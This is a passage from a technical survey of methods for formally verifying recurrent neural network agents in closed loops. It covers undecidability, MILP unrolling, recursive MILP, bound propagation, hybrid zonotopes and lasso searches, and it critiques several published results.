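They are right about the floor function, but the proof doesn't need all of it. Since the later digits are also 0, 1 or 2, x always lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. A continuous function can agree with ⌊x⌋ on these three ranges and climb in the gaps, much as σ(4q − 2) does in the base-4 encoding. The following ReLU network has this property:

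2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4))

The 2021 network also subtracts two values from 2, and one of its units computes ReLU(3x − 4). The network may well be correct for every number that can occur on the tape, even though it can't compute the floor function on the whole range.

The 2021 theorem also has a shorter proof that avoids the disputed function. A memoryless agent that observes the full state x can choose the action σ(Ax + c), which ReLU units can compute. If the environment again copies the action, the closed loop behaves exactly like the recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag, with the environment's state serving as the tape. The problem can therefore be undecidable even when the agent has no memory.

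### Exact numbers, and what remains possible

All these constructions need exact numbers of unlimited length. A stack of n symbols takes n base-4 digits, or 2n bits, and a machine may use any amount of tape. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number holds about twelve base-4 digits. Siegelmann and Sontag note that the problem is decidable if each unit can output only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. They thought it was probably also decidable for purely linear units, and found it remarkable that σ, which in a sense combines these two kinds of unit, makes it undecidable.

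If a computer stores the entire joint state with limited precision, the number of states is finite as well. An algorithm could then, in principle, decide any LTL formula by listing all the states and the steps between them. But the earlier Cart Pole example has 36 numbers, which at 32 bits each allow up to 2¹¹⁵² (about 10³⁴⁷) joint states, far too many to list.

Limiting only the agent's precision would not guarantee decidability, because the verifier's model of the environment usually uses real numbers, and a piecewise-linear environment can carry out the tape operations itself, whatever the agent does. Disturbances, however, can make the simulation fail. For example, a gust that shifts a stored number by 0.001 can alter every base-4 digit beyond about the fifth. The proofs above therefore don't establish that verification remains undecidable when such disturbances can affect every part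 of the joint state.

Undecidability is also a property of a whole class of problems. It means that no verifier for unbounded formulas can be sound, always stop and never return Unknown, however much time and memory it has. A verifier may still settle a particular case, and there is little reason to expect trained agents to resemble a network designed to run a Turing machine. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a Cart Pole agent with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole and the cart within set limits forever. The proof took less than 12 seconds for each of the four angle limits they tried. For an agent with a single layer of 16 units, they refuted the same four requirements in under three seconds each.

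## Checking a fixed number of steps

A constraint solver can in principle check any bounded formula, but the number of either-or choices can make the solver very slow. The methods published since 2019 differ in how many variables they need for the same question and in how much of the question they settle before the solver starts.

### Unrolling the network

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers once. By 2019 several groups had shown how to write such a network as a problem in mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which means solving linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Akintunde and colleagues built on this by converting the recurrent network into a feed-forward one, which they call unrolling. Suppose the agent has to choose its third action and its hidden state starts at zero. Leaving out the bias b, it computes

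h₁ = ReLU(Wₒ o₁)

h₂ = ReLU(Wₒ o₂ + Wₕ h₁)

h₃ = ReLU(Wₒ o₃ + Wₕ h₂)

These are three layers of an ordinary network that takes all three observations as one long input. It gives exactly the same output as the recurrent network, but only for sequences of length three. Computing the fourth action requires a longer network.

Each layer of a feed-forward network receives only the values of the layer before it, so the unrolled network has to carry o₂ and o₃ along until it needs them. Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to do this:

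- *Input on start* multiplies every observation by Wₒ in the first layer and carries the products Wₒ o₂ and Wₒ o₃.
- *Input on demand* carries the raw observations and multiplies each one by Wₒ in the layer that uses it.

For an agent with 16 hidden units that observes two numbers, input on start carries 16 numbers for each waiting observation and input on demand carries 2. Input on start would carry fewer if the agent observed more numbers than it has hidden units.

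The units that carry these values must leave them unchanged, but a ReLU turns every negative number into 0. Akintunde and colleagues describe the values as passing through unchanged, yet they define all hidden layers as ReLU layers. Their equivalence theorem therefore requires the carrying units to be linear. If every unit has to be a ReLU, two of them can carry one value, since v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).

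In a closed loop, the agent acts at every step, so checking k steps requires k unrolled networks, of lengths 1 to k. The environment's constraints connect these networks. To check ○ᵏC, the procedure collects all these constraints and uses the solver to search for an execution on which C fails at step k.

To check p U≤k q, the procedure moves forward one step at a time and keeps only the executions on which q has not yet held. If none remain, the verdict is True. If p fails on any that remain, the verdict is False, because p must hold until q does. Otherwise the procedure moves to the next step. If q still hasn't held on some execution after k steps, the verdict is False.

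### The pendulum test

Akintunde and colleagues tried both kinds of unrolling on the earlier pendulum agent with 16 hidden units. This agent observes the angle θ and the angular velocity, and it pushes with a force of −1 or 1. The pendulum starts between 0 and π/64 radians to the right of upright, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3 in the same direction. After n steps, it must lean less than ε to the left, written ○ⁿ(θ > −ε). They used n from 1 to 8 and four values of ε (π/10, π/30, π/50 and π/70), giving 32 checks for each kind of unrolling. The checks ran on a computer with a laptop processor and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the size of the MILP problem and the shortest and longest solving times over the four values of ε.

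| Steps | Input on start: variables / constraints | Time (seconds) | Input on demand: variables / constraints | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 / 336 | 0.01–0.07 | 273 / 336 | 0.004–0.01 |
| 4 | 2,494 / 3,101 | 0.4–7.2 | 1,590 / 1,971 | 0.2–5.4 |
| 6 | 5,788 / 7,211 | 3.3–74 | 3,008 / 3,736 | 0.4–14 |
| 8 | 11,130 / 13,881 | 240–693 | 4,970 / 6,181 | 0.66–0.70 |

The number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps in both cases, because the check needs one unrolled network for every step, and an unrolled network of length n has about n layers, each carrying up to n observations.

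Input on demand was faster in all but five of the cases in Akintunde and colleagues' figures, although they report that it was faster in all of them. The five exceptions were all at two or three steps, with differences of less than a third of a second. At eight steps, input on demand was between about 340 and 1,000 times as fast. They attribute the speedup to the smaller number of variables and constraints, but a problem with 2.2 times as many variables doesn't usually take hundreds of times as long.

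Another part of the explanation may be that a solver can stop as soon as it finds one violation, but has to rule out every combination of choices to prove that there is none. With input on demand and ε = π/10, the run time climbs to 32 seconds at seven steps and then falls to 0.7 seconds at eight. Similar drops occur at five steps for π/30, at four for π/50 and at three for π/70. In the last case the tool returned the failing execution described earlier, so the drops probably mark the first False verdict for each ε. If so, the very short times at eight steps show how quickly the solver found failures with this encoding, but are little guide to how long an eight-step proof would take.

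### Reusing the previous hidden state

Unrolling repeats a lot of work. An eight-step check contains eight copies of the first hidden state h₁, one in each unrolled network. The copies always have the same value, but each has its own variables, so the solver has to derive that they are equal.

In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio removed the repeated copies of the recurrent layer. They keep h₁ as a set of variables, define h₂ from those variables and the second observation, then define h₃ from h₂ and the third observation, and so on. Each step adds one copy of the layer, so an eight-step check uses 8 copies, while unrolling uses 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. For an agent with 16 hidden units, that is 128 recurrent units instead of 576.

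Hosseini and colleagues call the 2025 version of this method recursive MILP. It builds the constraints for step t by adding one more joint state to those for step t − 1. A disturbance such as wind adds another variable at each step, limited to the range the model allows, so the solver can select the most damaging gusts.

To check ○ᵗ(c·x ≤ d), the solver finds the largest value that c·xₜ can take under these constraints. If the maximum is at most d, the verdict is True. If it is larger, the solver's solution gives the beginning of a failing execution, including its starting point and every gust. For a formula that combines several steps, the verifier adds the negation of the whole formula to the constraints, as the decidability proof requires.

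The encoding is exact only because successive constraints share variables. Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 algorithm computes the set of possible actions, then applies the environment to the sets of states and actions. Taken literally, this pairs every state with every action, including actions the agent would take only in other states. If an agent pushes in the direction the pole leans, the pairs would include pushes in the opposite direction. Sharing the state variable between constraints keeps each action with the state that led to it. The printed algorithm also starts from the set C that the requirement describes, when it should start from the initial states. The 2025 version starts from the initial states and shares the variables.

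### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

Both encodings have to express y = ReLU(v) in a form that a MILP solver accepts. The usual way is called the big-M method, and it needs a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the input v. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the constraints are

y ≥ 0

y ≥ v

y ≤ u δ

y ≤ v − ℓ(1 − δ)

where δ must be 0 or 1. With δ = 1 the last line becomes y ≤ v. Together with the second line this gives y = v, and the first line then makes v at least 0. With δ = 0 the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second line makes v at most 0. The remaining constraint has no effect in either case, because it only repeats one of the known bounds. The name comes from textbooks in which a single large number M takes the place of −ℓ and u.

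Hosseini and colleagues give a different version in a footnote, replacing the last two lines with y = δv. This equation describes the ReLU correctly, but it isn't a linear constraint because it multiplies two unknowns. The four inequalities above are the ones to use when reproducing the method.

The bounds have to be correct. If v can reach 3 but the verifier sets u to 2, the third line rules out real executions, and the verifier may return True for a system that fails.

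They should also be tight, because of how MILP solvers work. A solver typically begins by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into ordinary linear programming. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a δ, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and continues with each copy. Tighter bounds bring the relaxed constraints closer to the real ReLU, so the solver can discard copies with no solution sooner.

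With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, for example, the relaxed constraints allow y to be as large as 0.75 at v = 0, where the correct value is 0. With careless bounds of −100 and 100 they allow 50. At every v between ℓ and u, the highest y they allow is

y = u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

which is the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). The relaxed constraints thus replace the bent graph of the ReLU with a triangle, which several of the methods below make use of.

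### Propagating bounds through time

Hosseini and colleagues obtain such bounds by bound propagation through time. The simplest form keeps an interval for each number in the joint state and updates all the intervals one step at a time. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper end of the interval for each term with a positive weight and the lower end for each term with a negative weight, and it does the opposite for the smallest value. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

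The small example network introduced earlier, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory z that starts at 0, has to satisfy z ≤ 2 after two steps and after three. The first step goes as follows:

- −x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so y₁ lies between 0 and 1.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so y₂ lies between 0 and 2.
- y₁ − y₂ + z lies between 0 − 2 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the new z lies between 0 and 1.

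In the second step z may already be 1, so the upper bound becomes 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and in the third step it becomes 3. The bounds prove that z ≤ 2 holds after two steps. After three steps the interval from 0 to 3 contains values above 2, so the verdict is Unknown.

The bounds are too high because the calculation treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. It combines y₁ = 1, which requires x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, with y₂ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0.

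Hosseini and colleagues also allow *linear* bound propagation, which bounds each unit by a linear expression in the inputs, so that some of the dependence survives. The triangle above gives y₁ ≤ (1 − x₁ + x₂)/2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂. Subtracting gives

y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1/2 − (3/2)x₁ − (1/2)x₂ ≤ 1/2

The memory can therefore grow by at most 0.5 per step according to these bounds, which is enough to settle step 3.

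An exact calculation needs only two cases. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ = x₂ − x₁ and y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁. If x₂ < x₁, then y₁ = 0 and y₁ − y₂ = −x₁ − x₂. In both cases y₁ − y₂ is never positive, so a memory that starts at 0 stays at 0.

| After | Upper bound on z from intervals | Upper bound from linear expressions | Exact value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
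| 5 steps | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

At five steps the linear bounds fail too. Both methods lose a little precision at each step and carry the loss into the next, so as the number of steps grows, both eventually fail even on a network this simple. Their advantage is speed, since each step needs only a few passes through the network and no search.

The published algorithm for bound propagation can wrongly report that the final box satisfies c·x ≤ d. It tests only two corners, the one where every coordinate has its lowest value and the one where every coordinate has its highest. If the weights in c have different signs, the maximum lies at another corner. For example, if x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1 and the requirement is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5, both tested corners give x₁ − x₂ = 0 and the algorithm returns True, but x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives 1. Using the highest value for each coordinate with a positive weight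 and the lowest for each with a negative weight, as the propagation itself does, fixes the error. The error doesn't affect requirements on a single coordinate, such as a limit on an angle.

### Fixing units before the solver starts

Bounds are useful even when they don't show whether the requirement holds. If they show that the input of a ReLU is never negative, the unit always outputs y = v. If they show that the input is never positive, the unit always outputs 0. In both cases one equation replaces the four big-M constraints and the binary variable δ. A unit whose bounds lie on both sides of zero is called unstable, and only unstable units need a binary variable. Hosseini and colleagues use the bounds in this way before running the solver, a technique they call adaptive splitting. The bounds also give the solver tighter values of ℓ and u for the unstable units.

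In the small network, the second unit's input is x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 2, so the unit is stable at every step. A three-step check has nine ReLUs and 2⁹ = 512 combinations of δ. Fixing the second unit in each step leaves six unstable ReLUs and 64 combinations. The solver can then show that z is 0, which interval bound propagation could not show.

The full 2025 procedure first tries bound propagation alone and stops if that proves the requirement. If not, it fixes the stable units and passes the rest to recursive MILP. The solver is exact, so the rough bounds don't reduce accuracy. But the bounds tend to widen as the horizon grows, so later steps usually contain fewer stable units.

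### The Lunar Lander comparison

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three approaches on a lunar lander that must land between two flags in the wind. The agent observes the lander's position and angle and whether each leg touches the ground, but not any velocities. It can fire one of three engines or none. Its network has two recurrent layers of 32 units, so a ten-step check involves 640 recurrent units before any of them are fixed. The requirement, ○ᵗ(|θ| < ε), is that the lander leans less than ε after t steps, where ε is π/30, π/20 or π/10 (6, 9 or 18 degrees).

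All the checks ran on a workstation with a 16-core processor and 256 GB of memory, and any check that took more than 10,000 seconds counted as a failure. The table gives the range of times in seconds over the three limits.

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP (2023) | Recursive MILP with bounds and adaptive splitting (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 2 | 195–211 | 13–20 | 0.1 |
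| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 9 | over 10,000 | 767–947 | 235–476 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Most of the progress came from dropping unrolling. At five steps, recursive MILP is about 100 times as fast as the unrolled version, which never finishes at six steps or more.

Bound propagation and adaptive splitting speed up checking less than Hosseini and colleagues claim. They write that for larger numbers of steps their method is around an order of magnitude faster than recursive MILP alone. In their table, it is 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast from four to eight steps, 2.0 to 3.3 times at nine and 3.5 to 4.1 times at ten. The speedup is far more than tenfold only at the shortest horizons, where bound propagation alone is enough to decide the property. Because the speedup grows from eight steps to ten,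 where the table ends, it might reach tenfold at longer horizons.

One entry in the table is hard to explain. At three steps, bound propagation alone decided the requirement with the π/30 limit, but the two wider limits needed the solver and took about 14 seconds each. The bounds don't depend on the limit, so if they proved that the lander leans less than π/30, they also proved that it leans less than π/20 and π/10. Perhaps they instead showed that the lander exceeds the π/30 limit, which would refute that requirement and leave the other two undecided. But the published algorithm has no step that returns False, so either the implementation differs from it or the entry is wrong.

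The run time of the 2025 method still grows steeply, by roughly 50 to 60 per cent with each added step between five and ten. If this rate continued, the checks would reach the 10,000-second limit at around 16 to 18 steps. A different agent or a looser requirement would change that figure, but a landing that takes hundreds of steps seems far too long for an exact check of this kind.

### Several agents and nested formulas

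The same encoding handles several agents. Hosseini and colleagues tested it on Simple Spread, a task in which n agents should spread out over n landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, moves in one of four directions or stays still, and has a network with two recurrent layers of 8 units each. With four agents, the joint state includes 64 memory values. The agents may start anywhere in a square from −1 to 1 in both directions.

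Let p mean that the first agent is within 0.1 of some landmark, with distance measured as the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, so that linear pieces describe it exactly. The two requirements are

ξₜ = □≤t ◇≤t p (within every window the agent visits a landmark)

χₜ = ◇≤t □≤t p (the agent reaches a landmark and then stays at one for t more steps)

Hosseini and colleagues checked both for two and for four agents and for every t from 0 to 9. At t = 9 the horizon is 18 steps. Bound propagation could not settle any of these cases, but recursive MILP decided them all. The run time grew almost exponentially with t.

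Hosseini and colleagues state that χₜ is true and ξₜ is false in all cases, but these verdicts can't both be correct. If an execution satisfies χₜ, then p holds from some step i ≤ t through step i + t. Step t lies in that stretch and in every window in ξₜ, so the execution also satisfies ξₜ. A system that satisfies χₜ therefore can't fail ξₜ.

The paper's text describes the two requirements in the opposite order from the formulas, so the verdicts may have been swapped. A swap would explain the contradiction for t ≥ 1 but not the verdicts at t = 0, where both formulas require only that the agent starts next to a landmark. With two landmarks, this holds in about one per cent of the starting square, so both verdicts should be False. The experiment shows that the method can process nested formulas for several agents, but its verdicts about these agents are unreliable.

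### Exact reachable sets, forwards and backwards

The methods described so far check one requirement for one set of starting states at a time, so changing either means running the solver again. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead compute a description of the reachable set, which they can then use to answer different questions.

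They describe sets as hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, called generators, along which a point may move by any amount up to a limit. A hybrid zonotope adds generators that allow only the two extreme positions, and linear equations that link the movements. In symbols, it contains all points

c + G ξ + B β

where c is the centre, the columns of G and B are the generators, each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, each entry of β is either −1 or 1, and ξ and β satisfy the given equations. The binary part lets one formula describe a set in several pieces. For example, 2.5 + 0.5ξ + 2β gives the interval from 0 to 1 when β = −1 and the interval from 4 to 5 when β = 1. The graph of a ReLU has two straight pieces, so a hybrid zonotope can represent it exactly with one binary generator.

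Zhang and Xu's method centers on the state-pair set, which contains every pair (x₁, xₜ) such that an execution starting in x₁ is in xₜ at step t. They get the forward reachable set by restricting x₁ to the initial states and reading off the possible values of xₜ. They get the backward reachable set by restricting xₜ to an unsafe region and reading off x₁. This set contains all the starting states that lead to the unsafe region in that number of steps, whereas recursive MILP returns a single failing execution.

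A recurrent layer complicates the construction because its input comes partly from the layer below and partly from its own previous hidden state. Zhang and Xu have to combine the sets of possible values for these two inputs, but pairing every value in one set with every value in the other would include infeasible histories. They therefore define the constrained product, which pairs only values that come from the same starting state. It serves the same purpose as the shared variables in recursive MILP.

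The method avoids unrolled networks, but the binary choices still accumulate over time. Every unstable ReLU at every step adds one binary generator, four continuous ones and three equations. Stable units add none of these, as in adaptive splitting. Zhang and Xu identify the stable units with CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation. To test whether a reachable set touches the unsafe region, they must still solve one MILP for each step after the first.

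To limit the computation, the user can cap the number of binary generators. The method then ranks all the unstable units, over all layers and steps, by the area of the triangle that the relaxed constraints allow. For bounds ℓ and u this area is −ℓu/2, or 1.5 for the earlier example of −1 and 3. The units with the largest triangles keep their exact graphs until the cap is reached, and the rest use the triangle instead. Each triangle contains the true graph, so the result is always an over-approximation. Zhang and Xu prove that raising the cap never enlarges this over-approximation, and that it is exact once the cap is at least the number of unstable units. With a lower cap, the method can only return Unknown if the computed set touches the unsafe region.

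Zhang and Xu make stricter assumptions than Hosseini and colleagues. All activation functions are ReLUs and all hidden states start at zero, though Zhang and Xu expect both restrictions to be easy to relax. There are no disturbances, so each starting state leads to exactly one execution. The main restriction is that a second recurrent network, trained on data, replaces the physical system. A proof is therefore about the two networks together, and it applies to the real system only if someone also bounds the second network's error.

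The main test has two carts connected by springs and dampers. One network with 4 hidden units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates a controller that plans ahead at each step. The state is the carts' two positions and two velocities, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Starting from a small box of states, the number of unstable ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. A cap of 9 therefore gave exact sets throughout, while a cap of 2 gave larger sets that contained the exact ones. In a separate example with 10 hidden units, tested with five caps, the computed reachable set at step 5 shrank as the cap rose.

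Zhang and Xu also chose an unsafe region for the carts and computed which initial states reach it at step 5. They then followed these states forward to obtain all the unsafe sequences. An engineer who wants to retrain an agent can learn more from this set than from one bad example. Finding the set generally takes more computation, because a backward calculation has to cover the whole region where dangerous initial states might lie, and a larger region tends to make more units unstable.

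Zhang and Xu give no run times, so their method's speed can't be compared with that of recursive MILP. Their example is also much smaller than the Lunar Lander test, with 12 hidden units rather than 64 and five time steps rather than ten. Nine binary variables allow only 512 combinations, which any MILP solver can handle. The ranking by triangle area has yet to be tested on a larger agent, where the cap would have to leave most of the unstable units relaxed.

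## What finite paths can settle about infinite executions

Exact checks of recurrent agents reach perhaps ten or twenty steps, but some can still answer questions about infinite executions. A single crash refutes □¬crash, and showing that every execution is upright by some fixed deadline proves ◇upright. Proving "always" and refuting "eventually" are harder because both depend on what happens after the checked steps. Proving "always" requires an invariant, and a finite path can sometimes refute "eventually" if it closes into a loop.

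### Bounded model checking

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), introduced this approach for systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits, and called it bounded model checking. The verifier negates the requirement and searches for an execution that satisfies the negation, looking only at the first k steps. If it finds none, it raises k and tries again. Because a circuit stores bits, the verifier can write the first k steps as one large formula with true-or-false variables and pass it to a solver for such formulas. For a neural agent, MILP constraints encode these steps instead. Because the search begins with small values of k, the first counterexample it finds is as short as possible, which makes it easier to understand.

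Their introductory example is a three-bit register. At each step the bits shift by one place, the last one drops out and a new one enters. The new bit should be 0, so that the register is empty (000) after three steps whatever it held at first. Because of a design error the new bit is always 1, and the verifier should refute ◇empty, the claim that the register is eventually empty. With k = 2 it looks for three successive contents, none empty, and a step from the third back to any of the three. The solver finds 111, 111, 111. Since 111 leads to 111, the register can stay that way forever. Without the step back, the three contents would not refute ◇empty, because they would not rule out the register becoming empty later.

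In a finite system such a search always reaches an answer. The register has seven possible contents other than 000, so a path that avoids 000 for eight states must repeat one of them and form a loop. If a search up to step 7 finds no such loop, every execution reaches 000 within seven steps. Biere and colleagues prove a general version for LTL. If some execution violates a formula, then so does one that ends in a repeating loop, and its length through the first pass of the loop is at most the number of states times 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the formula.

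### Arrival without a deadline

Real numbers take this guarantee away. In an earlier example a number doubled at every step, and every execution reached 1, but no deadline held for all of them. That example excluded 0 as a starting value, which may look like the cause of the trouble. The following version includes it:

x′ = min(2x, 1), where x starts anywhere from 0 to 1, and p is "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1"

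The system is piecewise-linear, since min(2x, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). An execution that starts at 0 satisfies p immediately, and the others behave as before. So ◇p is true, but ◇≤k p is still false for every k. A verifier that keeps raising k will therefore never prove ◇p.

A slightly larger target solves the problem here. If p is "x < 0.001 or x > 0.999", every execution arrives within ten steps. More generally, if every execution arrives, a common deadline exists whenever the next state is a continuous function of the current one, the set of starting states is bounded and includes its edges, and the target is defined by strict inequalities. This follows from a standard argument in topology (compactness), but the argument gives no way to calculate the deadline, which may be many more steps than a solver can handle. It also doesn't cover an agent that switches between "left" and "right", because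 a tiny change in its input can switch its action from one to the other.

Some trained agents meet short deadlines. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a tool called whiRL 2.0 on Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora remembers the recent past through a sliding window of three measurements for each of its last ten decisions, and has no hidden state. It feeds these 30 numbers into a neural network with 48 ReLU units. Aurora should eventually raise the sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, and lower it if they stay poor.

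To prove such a requirement, the tool searches for k successive states, starting anywhere, none of which satisfies p. If no such run exists, every execution reaches p within k − 1 steps. The proof for excellent conditions needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The one for poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

Amir and colleagues call this k-induction and contrast it with bounded model checking, which in their account can find violations but cannot prove their absence. The contrast is less sharp for "eventually". They let Aurora start in any state, so their search from arbitrary states is the same as a search from the initial states, and it proves ◇≤k−1 p. The two methods differ when the system can start only in certain states, because k-induction then also has to deal with states that no execution reaches. These states cause problems for agents with a hidden state,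 as the counter below illustrates.

### Lassos

A lasso is a finite execution whose last joint state (xₜ, hₜ) equals an earlier one, (xₛ, hₛ). It consists of a stem, up to step s, and a loop from step s to step t. The system can follow the stem once and then repeat the loop forever. If p fails at every step from 0 to t, then p never holds on this infinite execution, so ◇p is false.

This works because the set of possible successors, e(x, h), depends only on the joint state, not on the time or how the system got there. In a non-deterministic environment, repeating the loop may require the same disturbances each time, which the model permits. A lander might fail ◇landed only because the wind could repeat one unlucky pattern of gusts forever. The False verdict is still correct for the model, but an engineer may want to inspect the loop before retraining the agent.

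The hidden state has to repeat along with the environment's state. Consider an agent that counts its steps and begins to act once its count exceeds 3:

h′ = h + 1, action = ReLU(h − 3), x′ = x + action, with x = h = 0 at the start

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of x reaches 1 at step 5, so ◇(x ≥ 1) is true. A search that compared only x would find a repetition after one step and wrongly conclude that x stays at 0. A correct search compares the joint states (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on, which are all different, so it finds no lasso.

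The search also has to compare the whole state of the environment, including the parts hidden from the agent, because the agent's observation and memory can repeat when that state does not. For example, a pendulum passes through the same position at different speeds. If the agent can't observe the velocity, it may get the same observation both times even though the pendulum's next position differs.

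The counter also shows the difficulty with k-induction. If the search can start with any number in memory, it can start at x = 0 and h = −1,000, and x then stays at 0 for more than 1,000 steps. Starting values further below zero give longer runs, so the method fails for every k, although the real system needs only five steps. Ruling out these runs requires the invariant that h and x are never negative. With it, five steps are enough from every remaining state.

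### The published lasso algorithm

Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso as a single execution that returns to an earlier joint state, as above. Their algorithm for refuting ◇p works with sets instead:

1. P₀ contains the initial joint states that do not satisfy p.
2. For each step t up to the search depth k, Pₜ contains the successors of the states in Pₜ₋₁ that do not satisfy p.
3. If Pₜ has a joint state in common with any earlier set Pₛ, the algorithm returns False.
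4. If it gets to step k without finding such an overlap, it returns Unknown.

The third step is a mistake. The paper gives no worked example of the algorithm, but a small system shows the error. Suppose x starts anywhere from 0 to 1 and grows by 1 at each step, the agent's memory stays at 0, and the target is x ≥ 3. Then P₀ is the interval from 0 to 1 and P₁ is the interval from 1 to 2. Both contain x = 1, so the algorithm returns False at the first step. But x reaches 3 within three steps on every execution, so ◇(x ≥ 3) is true.

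The overlap comes from two different executions, one that starts at 1 and another that starts at 0 and reaches 1 a step later. Neither revisits a state. The published argument for the algorithm relies on the invalid inference that if a joint state lies in both sets, a single execution visits it at both times. The conference version and the longer version of the paper contain the same algorithm and argument.

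The algorithm is correct for a deterministic system with one initial joint state, because each set then contains at most one state and all these states belong to the same execution. Multiple initial joint states or a non-deterministic environment can cause a false alarm. For example, suppose x starts at 0 and grows by 1 or 2 at each step, and the target is again x ≥ 3. The value 2 is possible after one step and also after two, so the algorithm returns False at the second step, although every execution reaches the target within three steps.

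Requiring the two sets to be identical, not just to overlap, does not repair the test. In the doubling example, P₀ contains all the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Doubling them and removing those that reach the target leaves the same set, but no execution stays in it forever.

The correct test asks for one sequence of joint states (x₀, h₀), …, (xₜ, hₜ) in which

- the first is an initial joint state and each later one is a successor of the one before,
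- none of them satisfies p, and
- (xₜ, hₜ) = (xₛ, hₛ) for some s < t.

Recursive MILP already has variables for every joint state on the path, so the last condition adds only one equation for each number in the joint state, plus a choice of s. With a search depth of 20, there are 210 pairs of steps to compare.

All four requirements in the next table are true. The printed test wrongly refutes three of them, and the one-path test refutes none. The last column gives the smallest k for which ◇≤k p proves the requirement.

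| System | Requirement | Printed test | One-path test | Bounded proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = x + 1, from 0 to 1 | ◇(x ≥ 3) | False at step 1 | no lasso | k = 3 |
| x′ = x + 1 or x + 2, from 0 | ◇(x ≥ 3) | False at step 2 | no lasso | k = 3 |
| x′ = min(2x, 1), from 0 to 1 | ◇(x ≤ 0 ∨ x ≥ 1) | False at step 1 | no lasso | none |
| the step counter | ◇(x ≥ 1) | no overlap | no lasso | k = 5 |

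In the first, second and fourth rows, Pₜ eventually becomes empty. Every execution has then reached the target, which proves ◇p, but the printed algorithm has no step that returns True. Hosseini and colleagues get their True verdicts from a separate bounded check.

The program may not make the same mistake. A programmer who adds the equation (xₜ, hₜ) = (xₛ, hₛ) to a single copy of the recursive constraints has written the correct test, perhaps without noticing that it differs from the printed one. The program is wrong only if it describes the two sets with separate variables. According to the paper, the source code will be released, and readers could then check which of the two tests produced the published verdicts.

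Rounding can make even the correct test find a repetition that isn't there. MILP solvers accept an equation if its two sides differ by less than a small tolerance, often about a millionth. In the doubling example, a starting value of one ten-millionth differs from its successor by the same amount, which is within that tolerance, but the execution reaches 1 after 24 steps. A verifier should therefore confirm the repetition in exact arithmetic before it returns False.

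### Why over-approximated sets cannot provide lassos

Bound propagation is much faster than MILP, but Hosseini and colleagues warn against searching for lassos in the boxes it computes, because two boxes may overlap only in joint states that the system never reaches.

The correct one-path test doesn't help if the steps are over-approximated. For example, the small network from the earlier sections has a memory z that stays at 0, but interval bounds allow it to be as large as 1 after one step and 2 after two. Suppose the network controls a position s, which starts at 0 and changes by 1 − z at each step. Since z is really 0, the position goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and ◇(s ≥ 3) is true. But the interval bounds also allow z = 1 at step 1 and every later step, which keeps the position from moving. A search based on these bounds would find a path that goes to s = 1 and stays there forever. This path is a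 valid lasso in the over-approximated system, but it doesn't exist in the real one.

Over-approximation can still prove "eventually". If the whole box at step k lies inside the target, so does every joint state the system can reach at step k. Amir and colleagues use the same asymmetry when their tool simplifies a system by ignoring some of the network's inputs. A proof for the simplified system also holds for the original, but if the tool finds a counterexample, it goes back to the original system.

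Simplifications that remove executions, by contrast, can help find violations but can't rule them out. A verifier looking for a lasso can restrict its search to a few starting states or patterns of wind, because any lasso in the smaller system also exists in the full one. If it finds none, the omitted executions may still violate the property. Even an exact lasso search over the full system can miss a violation, because some violating executions never repeat a joint state.

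### The Pendulum test

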